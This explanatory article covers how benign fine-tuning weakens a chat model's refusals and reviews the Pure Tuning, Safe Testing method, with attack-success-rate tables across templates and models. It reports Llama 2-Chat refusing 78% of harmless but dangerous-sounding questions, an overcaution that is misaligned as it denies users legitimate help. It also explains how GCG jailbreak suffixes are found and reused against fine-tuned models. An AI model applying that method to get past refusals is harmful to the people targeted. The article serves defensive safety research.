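# Choosing prompt templates to preserve safety when fine-tuning a chat model

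## Chat templates, safety prompts and how fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples, so that it does a particular job better, such as solving maths problems or answering patients' questions. Developers often start from a chat model, which its maker has already trained to follow instructions and to refuse requests for help with crime, weapons or abuse. Fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even when the new examples contain nothing harmful and the developer means no harm, which researchers call benign fine-tuning. The damage depends partly on the fixed text that surrounds each message when the model reads it. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found that models kept far more of their refusals when the developer left safety instructions out of this text during fine-tuning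 and added them once the model was in service. They named the procedure Pure Tuning, Safe Testing (PTST).

### One request in two templates

Before a chat model receives a user's message, the serving software inserts it into a chat template, a string of fixed text and special tokens with a slot for the message. The model has learned to treat the special tokens as signals, for instance that a user's turn is beginning.

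Meta released Llama 2-Chat in 2023 for anyone to download. In chat:vanilla, the simplest chat template that Lyu and colleagues tried with the model, the prompt consists of a marker that opens the user's turn, the word "Question:", the user's request (for example, "How long is a film that starts at 7.40 and ends at 9.25?"), and a marker that closes the turn. The text the model writes next is its answer.

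A second template, chat:llama, keeps all of this and inserts a system prompt between the opening marker and the word "Question:". A system prompt is a block of instructions from the deployer, and Llama 2's format encloses it in its own pair of markers. This one is a safety prompt, meaning that it contains instructions to avoid harmful answers. Meta wrote it, and it adds some eighty words, which the user doesn't see, before the question about a film. It opens with "You are a helpful, respectful and honest assistant" and tells the model to give helpful but safe answers without harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal content. It also tells the model to explain itself when a question makes no sense and to avoid false information when it does not know the answer.

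The deployer can impose a template only on people who use the model through the deployer's own service. Lyu and colleagues assume this setting, in which an attacker can type anything into the template's user-input slot but cannot change the surrounding text or the model's weights. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can use any template, or none.

### What fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning works on finished examples. Each is one string made up of the template, a user's message in the gap, and the answer the developer wants. The model reads the string from left to right, and at each position in the answer it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that really comes next and adjusts the model's weights to make that token likelier. Only the answer counts towards the score; the template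 and the question serve as context. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the quantity to minimise as the sum, over all examples i, of

−log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where sᵢ is the system prompt, uᵢ the user's message and aᵢ the target answer, θ stands for the weights of the original chat model, and Δθ is the change that training makes to them.

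The template appears to the right of the vertical bar in the formula. Training on questions about film times in chat:vanilla makes correct answers more likely after that template's opening marker and the word "Question:". The formula doesn't determine what happens after a different opening, such as one with a safety prompt. The effect of the weight change may carry over fully, partly or hardly at all, and this can only be found by experiment.

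A chat model learns to refuse in an earlier round of training. A raw language model has learned to continue any text, including harmful text, so its maker then trains it to decline certain requests. According to *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025), the training data are a mixture of prompts from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful output), sample refusals and dialogues that follow a written policy. The maker may train on these directly, or use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers steer the model. Alssum and colleagues treat this safety training as the first of two tasks and the developer's fine-tuning as the second. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises error on the second task alone, so nothing in the objective limits error on the first. They call the loss of refusals catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's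 tendency to lose an old skill while it learns a new one. Qi and colleagues had offered that explanation earlier. They also raised the possibility that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, so that data rewarding only helpfulness may make the model less harmless.

### How researchers count refusals

Researchers usually measure safety by sending the model a list of harmful requests and counting the harmful answers. The percentage of harmful answers is called the attack success rate (ASR), though in most of these tests the "attack" is just a direct request. Since the lists run to hundreds of items, a second language model scores the answers. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the usage policy, the request, the answer and a scoring guide, and had it rate the harm from 1 to 5. They counted only the answers that scored 5, so an answer rated 4 does not raise the ASR. Lyu and colleagues use the same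 scale and cut-off.

Some lists of harmful requests detect weakened refusals that others miss. AdvBench, a common list, has 520 harmful instructions. Lyu and colleagues noticed that some fine-tuned models passed AdvBench but still answered other harmful requests, so they built DirectHarm4, which has 100 requests each on malware, illegal drugs, phishing and disinformation. They chose those categories because fine-tuned models tended to fail on them. DirectHarm4 is therefore good for detecting weakened refusals, but it gives a poor estimate of how often a deployed model would misbehave.

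ASR figures from different papers rarely match. Lyu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, an open-weight chat model from Mistral AI, on DirectHarm4 before any fine-tuning. With the bare chat template, it gave harmful answers to 50% of requests. For the same model and requests, *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 65.5%, as judged by Llama Guard 3, a Meta classifier that marks answers safe or unsafe. None of the five templates Lyu and colleagues tried on the untuned model gave a figure that high. Comparisons are safest within one paper, where the requests, judge and template stay fixed and only the fine-tuning changes.

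A low attack success rate (ASR) doesn't mean a model has good judgement, since a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. *Do as I Do (Safely)* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on 50 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to shoot a photo, and the model refused 78% of them.

Subject to those cautions, replacing the bare template with Llama 2's safety prompt lowered the DirectHarm4 ASR of untuned models in the main experiment of Lyu and colleagues. It fell from 2.75% to zero for Llama 2-Chat, from 50% to 4.5% for Mistral, and from 27.25% to 0.75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the same period. The safety prompt also reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Llama 2-Chat's accuracy fell from 20.32% to 6.52%, while the other two models lost much less.

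### Harmless data weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues were the first to report that fine-tuning on data with no harmful content could undo refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for one epoch (one pass through the data). Two of their datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, contain everyday instructions with helpful answers. A third, LLaVA-Instruct, pairs instructions with images, and they used it only for Llama 2, after attaching an image encoder. They used the officially recommended settings for Llama 2. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions they had written, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. The table gives the share of those instructions that received an answer with the maximum harm score of 5, which is equivalent to an ASR.

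| Model | Harmless training data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting figures for the same model vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Qi and colleagues kept that prompt constant within each row, so the rise is due to fine-tuning. In every benign run, safety fell more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories. On Alpaca, a larger learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and smaller batches of examples generally weakened safety further, but more epochs did not reliably do so. Qi and colleagues suspect that heavy overtraining also impairs the model's ability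 to answer harmful requests.

Lyu and colleagues raised a fair objection to this design. Llama 2-Chat already follows instructions well, and fine-tuning it on Alpaca made it worse at this. In their replication, its win rate on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of instruction-following, fell from 82.92% to about 26%, so a developer would have no reason to ship the fine-tuned model. The experiment shows that harmless data can weaken refusals, but not whether this also happens when fine-tuning makes the model better at something, which is the case developers care about.

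### Does narrow task data do the same?

Much commercial fine-tuning uses narrow data with one right answer per question, and the evidence on whether this weakens refusals conflicts. Eiras and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on seven such datasets of true-or-false questions, multiple choice, sentence completion and maths. With the prompt format usually recommended for each dataset, the attack success rate on AdvBench stayed at zero for all seven. On a second list of harmful questions it was 14% to 18%, slightly below the untuned model's 19%. They concluded that well-meaning users were unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident.

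Zhang and colleagues dispute this in a paper of August 2026. They fine-tuned three chat models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, on seven tasks, including maths, medical questions, code and translation, at two learning rates, 2×10⁻⁵ and 2×10⁻⁴. ASR rose substantially more at the higher rate for all three models and on most tasks. Mistral, which began with by far the weakest refusals, deteriorated badly even at the lower rate.

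Before fine-tuning, the ASR on DirectHarm4 was 12.75% for Llama 3, 9.5% for Qwen2.5 and 65.5% for Mistral. After fine-tuning at the higher rate, the average ASR over the seven tasks was 20.24%, 19.06% and 78.75% respectively. These later figures also average over three lists of requests, including DirectHarm4, so subtracting the earlier figures from them does not show how much fine-tuning weakened safety. The spread between tasks is more informative. Llama 3's ASR was 13.96% after fine-tuning on translation and 30.96% after GSM8K, while Mistral's was 67.53% and 90.27%.

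Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier work looked reassuring because it began with safer models and trained them gently. Eiras and colleagues did train for a single epoch at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵. The evidence is stronger for the learning rate than for the starting model, because Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rate while holding model and task fixed, and Qi and colleagues had seen the same tendency on Alpaca. The evidence for the starting model rests on one weak model out of three. That part of the explanation is plausible, but the three models come from different makers and differ in much besides their initial refusals.

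The choice of test list probably plays a part too. Lyu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on GSM8K, one of the tasks that Eiras and colleagues used, but at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for six epochs. With the bare chat template in training and testing, the ASR barely moved on AdvBench, from 0.19% to 0.26%, but rose from 2.75% to 11% on DirectHarm4. A researcher using only AdvBench would have concluded that the model was unharmed. The test list cannot fully explain the difference, though, because the ASR on the second list used by Eiras and colleagues had plenty of room to rise and did not.

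Alssum and colleagues also found that attack success rates rose after fine-tuning on maths, sentiment classification and code. They did their own safety training on base Llama 2 and Mistral models, so their models' initial refusals may have been more fragile than a commercial model's.

Based on these studies, fine-tuning may do little harm to safety with narrow data, a well-protected starting model and a low learning rate. But developers who want better task performance have a reason to use other settings. Zhang and colleagues found that the higher learning rate generally gave better task scores, and Lyu and colleagues had picked their own settings for the best maths results. A developer who tunes for accuracy and never checks refusals is likely to end up with settings that weaken them.

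### The advice to match templates

The usual advice is to use the same prompt template in training and deployment to preserve performance. A model adapts to the inputs it sees in training, so changing the template at test time is a distribution shift that can undo some of what it learned. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on GSM8K using the Alpaca template without chat markers. The model scored 33.99% when tested with the same template, but only 6.06% with a plain "Question" and "Answer" template. The untuned model scored 15.31% with that plain template.

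Model providers have generally built the rule into their tools. According to Lyu and colleagues, the official fine-tuning code for the open models they studied usually applies the same template to fine-tuning and inference. OpenAI's format for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo allowed a system message in each training example, so the natural way to follow the rule was to paste the production system prompt into every example. If that prompt contains safety instructions, the training data then pairs them with thousands of ordinary answers and, usually, no refusals.

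Early research on benign fine-tuning also followed the rule of using the same template for training and testing. Qi and colleagues deliberately matched their system prompts to keep the prompt's own effect on safety out of the comparison. Their results therefore don't show what would have happened with a different test template.

### What happened to Llama 2's safety prompt

Meta's handling of its own safety prompt shows that chat model developers have not always matched their prompts. Lyu and colleagues describe how Meta used a method called context distillation in the safety training of Llama 2-Chat. Meta had the model answer with a safety prompt, then fine-tuned it on the safe responses with the prompt removed. The aim was to build the prompt's effect into the weights, so that the model would behave as if the prompt were there even when it was absent.

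Meta nevertheless ran all the evaluations in its technical report with a safety prompt, to improve the results further, and then made that prompt the default in its official code. In August 2023, soon after the release, it removed the default to make the model more helpful, accepting some loss of safety. The model's maths score had fallen from 20.32% to 6.52% under the prompt, which suggests how much helpfulness users had been losing. The prompt remains in Meta's repository as part of an example. Anyone who now runs the model on the default settings does so without the safety prompt that Meta used in its evaluations.

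Mistral AI published a safety prompt that was shorter than Meta's and, according to the company, reduced helpfulness less. Users could turn it on with a single option. MosaicML, the maker of the MPT chat models, had its software add a brief system prompt about a helpful and honest assistant whenever the user supplied none. The maker's default may therefore determine whether a developer fine-tunes one of these models with a system prompt.

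Meta had already used different templates for training and testing in context distillation. It trained the model on safe responses without a safety prompt, then evaluated the finished model with one. Lyu and colleagues asked whether the same separation would protect refusals when the training data were maths problems or medical conversations unrelated to safety.

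## Fine-tuning without the safety prompt and serving with it

Lyu and colleagues found that this separation protected refusals. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned a chat model on school maths without a safety prompt and tested it with one. It gave harmful answers to about 1% of the requests in DirectHarm4, compared with 18% for a copy that was both fine-tuned and tested with the safety prompt. They called PTST "Free Tune, Safe Test" (FTST) in a workshop version of the paper, also from 2024.

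### The procedure

The owner of the model, meaning whoever fine-tunes it and then runs it for users, follows these steps.

1. Before training, write the test template, which is the full text that will surround each user's message in service. It includes the chat model's own markers, any instructions for the task, and a safety prompt.
2. Copy the test template and delete the safety prompt from the copy. The copy is the training template.
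3. Put every training example into the training template and fine-tune as usual.
4. In service, put every user's message into the test template, so that the safety prompt is always there.

In training, the question about the length of a film appears in chat:vanilla, followed by the correct answer. In service, users' questions appear in chat:llama, which is the same template plus Meta's safety prompt. No training example used chat:llama, so the owner is relying on both the new maths skill and the old refusals to carry over to it.

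Lyu and colleagues define PTST more loosely than step 2, counting any training template without a safety prompt. They tried four such templates. Step 2 is stricter because, in their results, accuracy held up best when the training and serving templates differed only in the safety prompt.

Task instructions belong in both the training and test templates. For a dataset of medical conversations, Lyu and colleagues used both templates to tell the model that it was a doctor answering from a patient's description. They put safety instructions before this text only in the test template.

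PTST needs no change to the training data, the training objective or the code. It makes every prompt longer at serving time, but so does using the safety prompt for both fine-tuning and serving.

### The setting it assumes

PTST is for an owner who means no harm and controls the prompt. In the setting Lyu and colleagues describe, the owner starts from a chat model that already refuses harmful requests, fine-tunes it on harmless data, and has some measure of how well it does the new job. The owner then runs the model online, where all users, including attackers, can only send messages through the test template. Attackers do not know exactly which data went into training.

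This setting excludes some common arrangements in which the owner cannot enforce a template. For example, the owner may publish the fine-tuned weights, or may let customers write their own system prompts without having its software add the safety prompt as well.

Lyu and colleagues also test mostly plain harmful requests, which the untuned model mostly refuses when it has a suitable template. They mostly leave out jailbreaks, prompts crafted to get a model past its refusals. Jailbreaks work on untuned models too, and Lyu and colleagues think defending against them requires better safety training by the model's maker.

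### How the maths experiment worked

The experiment fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. These problems have no obvious connection with harmful requests, and training on them makes the model better at maths, so the experiment avoids the weakness of the Alpaca experiments. Training ran for six epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the settings that gave the best maths results with chat:vanilla. Researchers still use this model and task together. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) reports how Llama 2-Chat models fine-tuned on GSM8K respond to plain harmful requests and to three kinds of jailbreak.

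Lyu and colleagues compared five templates.

| Template | Chat markers | Text around the user's message | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| text:vanilla | No | "Question:" before it, "Answer:" after it | No |
| text:alpaca | No | A sentence introducing a task, then headings for the instruction and the response | No |
| chat:vanilla | Yes | "Question:" before it | No |
| chat:alpaca | Yes | The Alpaca text, with its opening sentence in the system prompt | No |
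| chat:llama | Yes | "Question:" before it | Meta's, in the system prompt |

The two text templates lack the markers that Llama 2-Chat learned to associate with a conversation. Some developers use these templates anyway, and the Alpaca text in particular has spread between projects. Qi and colleagues used chat:alpaca in their experiments on Llama 2. Its system prompt only introduces the task and does not mention safety.

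Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the model three times with each of the five templates, using different random seeds, and tested all fifteen resulting models with every template. They write A:B for a model trained with template A and tested with template B, so chat:vanilla:chat:llama is a model trained with the bare chat format and tested with Meta's safety prompt.

A maths answer counted as correct if its last number exactly matched the right answer. This works for most replies, but a reply that gives the right answer and then includes another number counts as wrong. A template that makes replies longer could therefore lower the score without making the model's arithmetic worse.

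For harmful requests, they used AdvBench and their own DirectHarm4. They chose DirectHarm4's four categories from about ten, then had GPT-4 generate requests from a description of each. This worked for malware and phishing, so they stopped at 100 requests per category and edited them by hand. For drugs and disinformation, the first results were too mild or too vague. They wrote a few good examples themselves, had GPT-4 imitate them, used the best imitations as new examples, and picked 100 requests from about 300 for each category.

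The requests are direct, such as an instruction to write a phishing email in a bank's name. Lyu and colleagues used no trickery because they regard refusing such requests as the least a safe model should do. GPT-4 wrote most of the requests and also graded the answers, but this applies equally to every pair of templates and shouldn't favour one over another.

### The results

The following table shows GSM8K accuracy, in per cent, for the three chat templates, with ± standard deviations over the three seeds.

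| Training template | Tested with chat:vanilla | Tested with chat:alpaca | Tested with chat:llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 20.32 | 20.62 | 6.52 |
| chat:vanilla | 33.39 ± 0.41 | 24.74 ± 0.88 | 30.00 ± 0.83 |
| chat:alpaca | 15.57 ± 2.02 | 33.08 ± 0.56 | 21.76 ± 2.25 |
| chat:llama | 31.59 ± 0.50 | 31.01 ± 1.10 | 33.51 ± 0.17 |

The next table gives the ASR of the same models on DirectHarm4, again in per cent.

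| Training template | Tested with chat:vanilla | Tested with chat:alpaca | Tested with chat:llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 2.75 | 4.75 | 0.00 |
| chat:vanilla | 11.00 ± 0.82 | 20.50 ± 1.08 | 1.08 ± 0.12 |
| chat:alpaca | 8.08 ± 0.47 | 46.42 ± 2.09 | 1.00 ± 0.20 |
| chat:llama | 6.83 ± 0.24 | 18.92 ± 4.13 | 18.08 ± 2.49 |

Owners choose a test template for their users and then decide how to train, so the useful comparison is within each column. In every column, the model trained with the test template has the highest accuracy of the three fine-tuned models, but also the highest ASR. In this experiment, following the usual advice to match templates therefore gave the most accurate but least safe model each time.

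When Meta's safety prompt was included in every training example and at test time, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from zero to 18.08%, or about 72 of 400 requests. The model trained and tested without a safety prompt reached 11.00%, so using the prompt throughout left the model less safe than never using it.

Training with chat:vanilla and testing with chat:llama gave an ASR of 1.08%, or about four requests out of 400. That is above the untuned model's zero but far below 18.08%, a gap many times larger than the variation between seeds. Accuracy was 30.00%, against 33.51% for the model trained and tested with chat:llama.

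The ASRs of 1.08% and 11.00% come from the same weights, trained with chat:vanilla, and only the test template differs. Fine-tuning therefore still damages the model's refusals under PTST, but the damage rarely appears when the model is served with the safety prompt. Anyone who can remove that prompt can raise the ASR to 11.00%, and anyone who can also remove the chat markers and use text:vanilla can raise it to 34.08%.

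Changing the template does not help by itself. The model trained with chat:vanilla did worse when tested with chat:alpaca, at 20.50%, than with chat:vanilla. Chat:alpaca changes the prompt a good deal but doesn't mention safety. The low figures appear when the test template contains a safety prompt that the training examples lacked.

The reverse of PTST is to train with the safety prompt and serve without it. A model trained with chat:llama and tested with chat:vanilla had an ASR of 6.83% and an accuracy of 31.59%. It was safer and slightly less accurate than a model trained and tested with chat:vanilla, but its ASR was still about two and a half times the untuned model's 2.75%.

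AdvBench again detected little of this. With chat:llama in both training and testing, the ASR on AdvBench was 0.32%, or fewer than two of the 520 requests. Of the nine pairs of chat templates, only chat:alpaca in both training and testing exceeded 1%, at 4.55%.

Before fine-tuning, the text templates were already much less safe, with a DirectHarm4 ASR of 11.75% for text:vanilla and 16.25% for text:alpaca. Using the same text template in training and testing raised these figures to 40.08% and 57.50%. But when Lyu and colleagues tested models trained with either text template using chat:llama, the ASR was below 0.5%. Testing with chat:llama restores both the chat markers and the safety prompt, so the result does not separate their effects.

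Training and testing with the same template was least safe in all cases but one. When tested with text:alpaca, the model trained with chat:llama reached 63.00%, higher than the model trained with text:alpaca. This matters little to an owner, since few would train with a safety prompt and then serve with neither a safety prompt nor chat markers.

The results vary with more than the random seed. Another table in the paper, which Lyu and colleagues label as single runs, gives 15.75% instead of 18.08% for fine-tuning and serving with chat:llama, and 1.83% instead of 1.08% for PTST. The ordering is the same, but small differences between low figures, such as 1.08% and 1.00%, mean very little.

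### How much accuracy it costs

An owner fine-tunes a model to improve it, so the natural way to state the cost is as a share of the improvement. The untuned model's best score was 20.62%, with chat:alpaca. The best fine-tuned score among the chat templates was 33.51%, with chat:llama in both places. Fine-tuning could therefore gain 33.51 − 20.62 = 12.89 percentage points. The share that PTST keeps is

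(PTST accuracy − 20.62) / 12.89

Training with chat:vanilla and testing with chat:llama keeps (30.00 − 20.62) / 12.89, or about 73%, of the gain and lowers the ASR from 18.08% to 1.08%.

After training with chat:alpaca, the share of the gain kept is (21.76 − 20.62) / 12.89 = 1.14 / 12.89, or about 9%. This 1.14-point gain is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds (2.25 points). The model had an ASR of 1.00%, so on safety alone it looks as good as the model trained with chat:vanilla. But the untuned model served with chat:vanilla had an accuracy of 20.32% and an ASR of 2.75%, so fine-tuning would have gained the owner almost nothing. The two text templates kept somewhat more of the gain, 24% and 26%.

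Lyu and colleagues write that PTST kept most of the improvement with all four training templates. That is correct if improvement is measured from the untuned model with the safety prompt, which scored only 6.52%. On that measure, even chat:alpaca training keeps 56% of the gain, and chat:vanilla training keeps 87%. This starting point suits an owner who would never serve the model without the safety prompt. For anyone else, it overstates the benefit of PTST, because much of the apparent gain only recovers accuracy that the safety prompt had taken away.

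Chat:alpaca probably does so badly because switching from it to chat:llama both replaces the system prompt and removes the headings around the question. Switching from chat:vanilla to chat:llama only adds the safety prompt, since both templates put the same word before the question and the same marker after it. The number of changes can't be the whole explanation, though, because the model trained with chat:llama still scored 31.01% with chat:alpaca, where the same changes happen in reverse.

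Whatever the reason, the training template should be the test template with only the safety prompt removed. If the training data is already in the Alpaca format, reformatting it before training is better than relying on the model's skill carrying over to the test template.

Fine-tuning also reduced the accuracy lost by adding the safety prompt, from 13.80 points for the untuned model to 3.39 points for the model trained with chat:vanilla. An owner who stopped using Meta's prompt with the original model because it lowered its maths accuracy would have good reason to try it again after fine-tuning.

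### Whether shorter training would do as well

Since refusals weaken during training, an owner might use the same template for training and serving but stop training earlier. Lyu and colleagues tested this by measuring accuracy and ASR on DirectHarm4 at different points in the six epochs. They compared chat:vanilla for both training and serving, chat:llama for both, and PTST with chat:vanilla in training.

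With matched templates, accuracy and ASR generally rose together during training, and safety had already declined after the first epoch. PTST kept ASR low throughout and was safer than either matched approach at every stopping point. Stopping early with matched templates therefore gives up some accuracy without making the model as safe as PTST does.

The comparison covers only one learning rate, and Lyu and colleagues say that cost kept them from trying more settings. Testing one model with one template on one list of harmful requests cost more than five dollars in OpenAI fees for GPT-4's grading, and the main experiment alone needed 75 such tests per list. Qi and colleagues found on Alpaca that a larger learning rate generally weakened refusals further, so a lower one with matched templates might narrow the gap, but the early-stopping results don't settle whether it would.

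### Two other ways to add safety at serving

An owner could also add text other than Meta's safety prompt. Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two defences that other researchers published in 2023 to protect chat models from jailbreaks.

Self-Reminder puts a safety instruction before and after the user's message. The system prompt tells the model to be responsible and avoid harmful or misleading content, and a sentence after the message repeats this, so the reminder is the last text the model processes before it answers.

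In-context Defense precedes the user's message with an invented exchange in which a user asks for a tutorial on making a bomb and the assistant declines and explains why. This gives the model an example of a refusal rather than an instruction.

The table compares each defence when the model is trained with the same template used in testing and when it is trained with chat:vanilla (PTST). The figures are percentages, and ASR is measured on DirectHarm4.

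| Test template | ASR, same template in training | ASR, chat:vanilla in training | Accuracy, same template in training | Accuracy, chat:vanilla in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chat:llama | 18.08 | 1.08 | 33.51 | 30.00 |
| Self-Reminder | 21.50 | 0.17 | 30.07 | 31.26 |
| In-context Defense | 27.58 | 0.42 | 30.18 | 28.86 |

Both defences failed badly when the training examples contained them, doing worse than Meta's prompt, but both did better than Meta's prompt when the model was trained with chat:vanilla. An ASR of 0.17% is two harmful answers out of 1,200, from 400 requests on each of three seeds.

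Self-Reminder is the most attractive option in these results. The model trained with chat:vanilla scored slightly higher on maths with Self-Reminder than the model trained with Self-Reminder, so changing the template did not reduce accuracy in this case. Measured as before from the best untuned score, Self-Reminder keeps about 83% of the possible gain, while In-context Defense keeps about 64%. The training template also matters, since accuracy with Self-Reminder after chat:alpaca training was 17.38%, below the untuned model's best.

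Some pairs of training and test prompts did well despite breaking the PTST rule. When Lyu and colleagues trained the model with Meta's safety prompt and tested it with In-context Defense, its ASR was 1.58% and its accuracy was 32.17%, higher than that of any PTST pair in the table. Training with Self-Reminder and testing with In-context Defense gave an ASR of 3.08%, and swapping the two gave 3.00%. In-context Defense is very different from the two written instructions, which may be why safety held up when training used one kind of prompt and testing used the other.

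Replacing one written instruction with another worked less well. The model trained with Meta's prompt had an ASR of 6.92% when served with Self-Reminder, and the model trained with Self-Reminder had an ASR of 10.08% when served with Meta's prompt. Someone who has already trained a model with a safety prompt might therefore try serving it with an example of a refusal instead. The evidence for this comes from one model and one task, and training without the safety prompt gave lower ASRs with all three defences.

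### Ready-made adversarial suffixes

Lyu and colleagues ran one test with a jailbreak, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG uses a model's weights to search for a string of characters, often nonsense, that makes the model more likely to begin a helpful answer when the string follows a harmful request. JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreaks, contains 100 harmful requests with suffixes that its makers found by running GCG on the original 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. Lyu and colleagues sent these unaltered to the fine-tuned models. The attack fits the assumed setting because an attacker without the fine-tuned weights could still copy suffixes prepared for the public model.

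The table gives the ASR in per cent, averaged over three seeds for the fine-tuned models.

| Training template | Tested with chat:vanilla | Tested with chat:alpaca | Tested with chat:llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 4.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| chat:vanilla | 36.67 | 24.00 | 15.00 |
| chat:alpaca | 21.33 | 31.67 | 11.33 |
| chat:llama | 38.33 | 31.33 | 23.67 |

The untuned model resisted nearly all of the suffixes, although they were designed for it. Fine-tuning removed much of this resistance. PTST again gave the lowest rates in the chat:llama column, but the protection was much weaker than for plain requests. When served with the safety prompt, the model trained with chat:vanilla gave harmful answers to 15.00% of the requests with suffixes, compared with 2.00% for the untuned model and 23.67% for the model also fine-tuned with it. The size of the improvement is uncertain because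 there were only 100 requests and the 15.00% has a standard deviation of more than four points.

Models trained with the text templates did better under chat:llama, at 7.67% for text:vanilla and 5.67% for text:alpaca, but they kept only about a quarter of the accuracy gain. PTST is a partial defence for an owner who expects users to try published jailbreaks. Suffixes made for the fine-tuned model might work more often, but an attacker would need its weights to search for them with GCG.

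## Which models, tasks and safety prompts it has worked for

The maths experiment on Llama 2-Chat used one small model, one dataset and one main safety prompt, but developers will usually use different ones. Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison with two more chat models, two more kinds of training data and two more safety prompts, and a later group tried PTST on newer models.

The right baseline in each case is the untuned model under the same safety prompt. The gap between PTST and matched templates measures the improvement over usual practice, but an owner also needs to know how much safety fine-tuning still costs. One number combines the two comparisons. With all three attack success rates (ASRs) measured under the same safety prompt, the share of the damage that PTST avoids is

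(matched ASR − PTST ASR) / (matched ASR − untuned ASR)

Fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat on GSM8K raised its attack success rate on DirectHarm4 from zero to 18.08% when fine-tuning and testing used the same template, but only to 1.08% with PTST. PTST therefore avoided 94% of the increase.

### The starting model

Lyu and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo (the June 2023 version) and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2. They trained GPT-3.5 for one epoch through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which set the batch size and learning rate automatically. They trained Mistral for six epochs, as they had Llama 2. Mistral's format has no special markers for a system prompt, so they put the safety prompt directly before the user's message.

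The table gives results for models tested with chat:llama, the template that contains Meta's safety prompt. All figures are percentages, and ASR is measured on DirectHarm4.

| Model | Training template | ASR | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | None (untuned) | 0.75 | 69.45 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | chat:vanilla | 4.50 | 72.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | chat:alpaca | 4.50 | 63.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | chat:llama (matched) | 27.00 | 73.09 |
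| Mistral 7B | None (untuned) | 4.50 | 28.13 |
| Mistral 7B | text:vanilla | 5.75 | 49.36 |
| Mistral 7B | text:alpaca | 11.50 | 51.48 |
| Mistral 7B | chat:vanilla | 19.00 | 51.55 |
| Mistral 7B | chat:alpaca | 19.00 | 50.42 |
| Mistral 7B | chat:llama (matched) | 48.00 | 51.86 |

With chat:vanilla in training, PTST avoided 86% of the increase in harmful answers seen in the matched GPT-3.5 model and 67% of the increase in the matched Mistral model. Of the 400 requests, the untuned GPT-3.5 answered 3 harmfully, the PTST model 18 and the matched model 108. For Mistral the counts were 18, 76 and 192, so the PTST model was far safer than the matched one but still answered nearly a fifth of the requests harmfully.

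PTST gave the least protection to the model whose refusals were weakest to begin with. Before fine-tuning, ASR under the safety prompt was 0% for Llama 2-Chat, 0.75% for GPT-3.5 and 4.50% for Mistral, and the share of damage that PTST avoided fell in the same order. Three models from three makers are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible because PTST relies on refusals the maker built into the model. The untuned model's ASR under the intended safety prompt is easy to measure, and if it is high, PTST alone may not be enough.

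The Mistral results also cast doubt on always keeping the training template as close as possible to the test template. Training with text:vanilla, which has neither chat markers nor a safety prompt, gave an ASR of 5.75%, close to the untuned model's, and accuracy was about two points lower than with chat:vanilla. On Llama 2-Chat, the text templates also gave very low ASRs but lost about three-quarters of the accuracy gain. The skill seems to carry over between templates more easily on Mistral. The owner of a similar model could reasonably try a plain-text training template as well, though this evidence comes from a single run.

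The GPT-3.5 accuracy figures are weak evidence on whether PTST preserves the benefit of fine-tuning, because fine-tuning barely improved accuracy. The untuned model already scored 71.11% with the bare chat template, and the best fine-tuned score was 73.09%. Training with chat:alpaca and serving with the safety prompt gave 63.00%, more than six points below the untuned model under that prompt. Training with chat:alpaca also kept the refusals and lost most of the skill on Llama 2-Chat.

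Tests can also easily miss the damage fine-tuning does to GPT-3.5's safety. When the model was trained and tested with the bare template, its ASR on DirectHarm4 was 22.75%, lower than the untuned model's 27.25%, so a developer who checked only that template would have concluded that fine-tuning had made the model slightly safer. When it was trained and tested with the safety prompt, it answered only one of AdvBench's 520 requests harmfully, but 27.00% of the requests in DirectHarm4.

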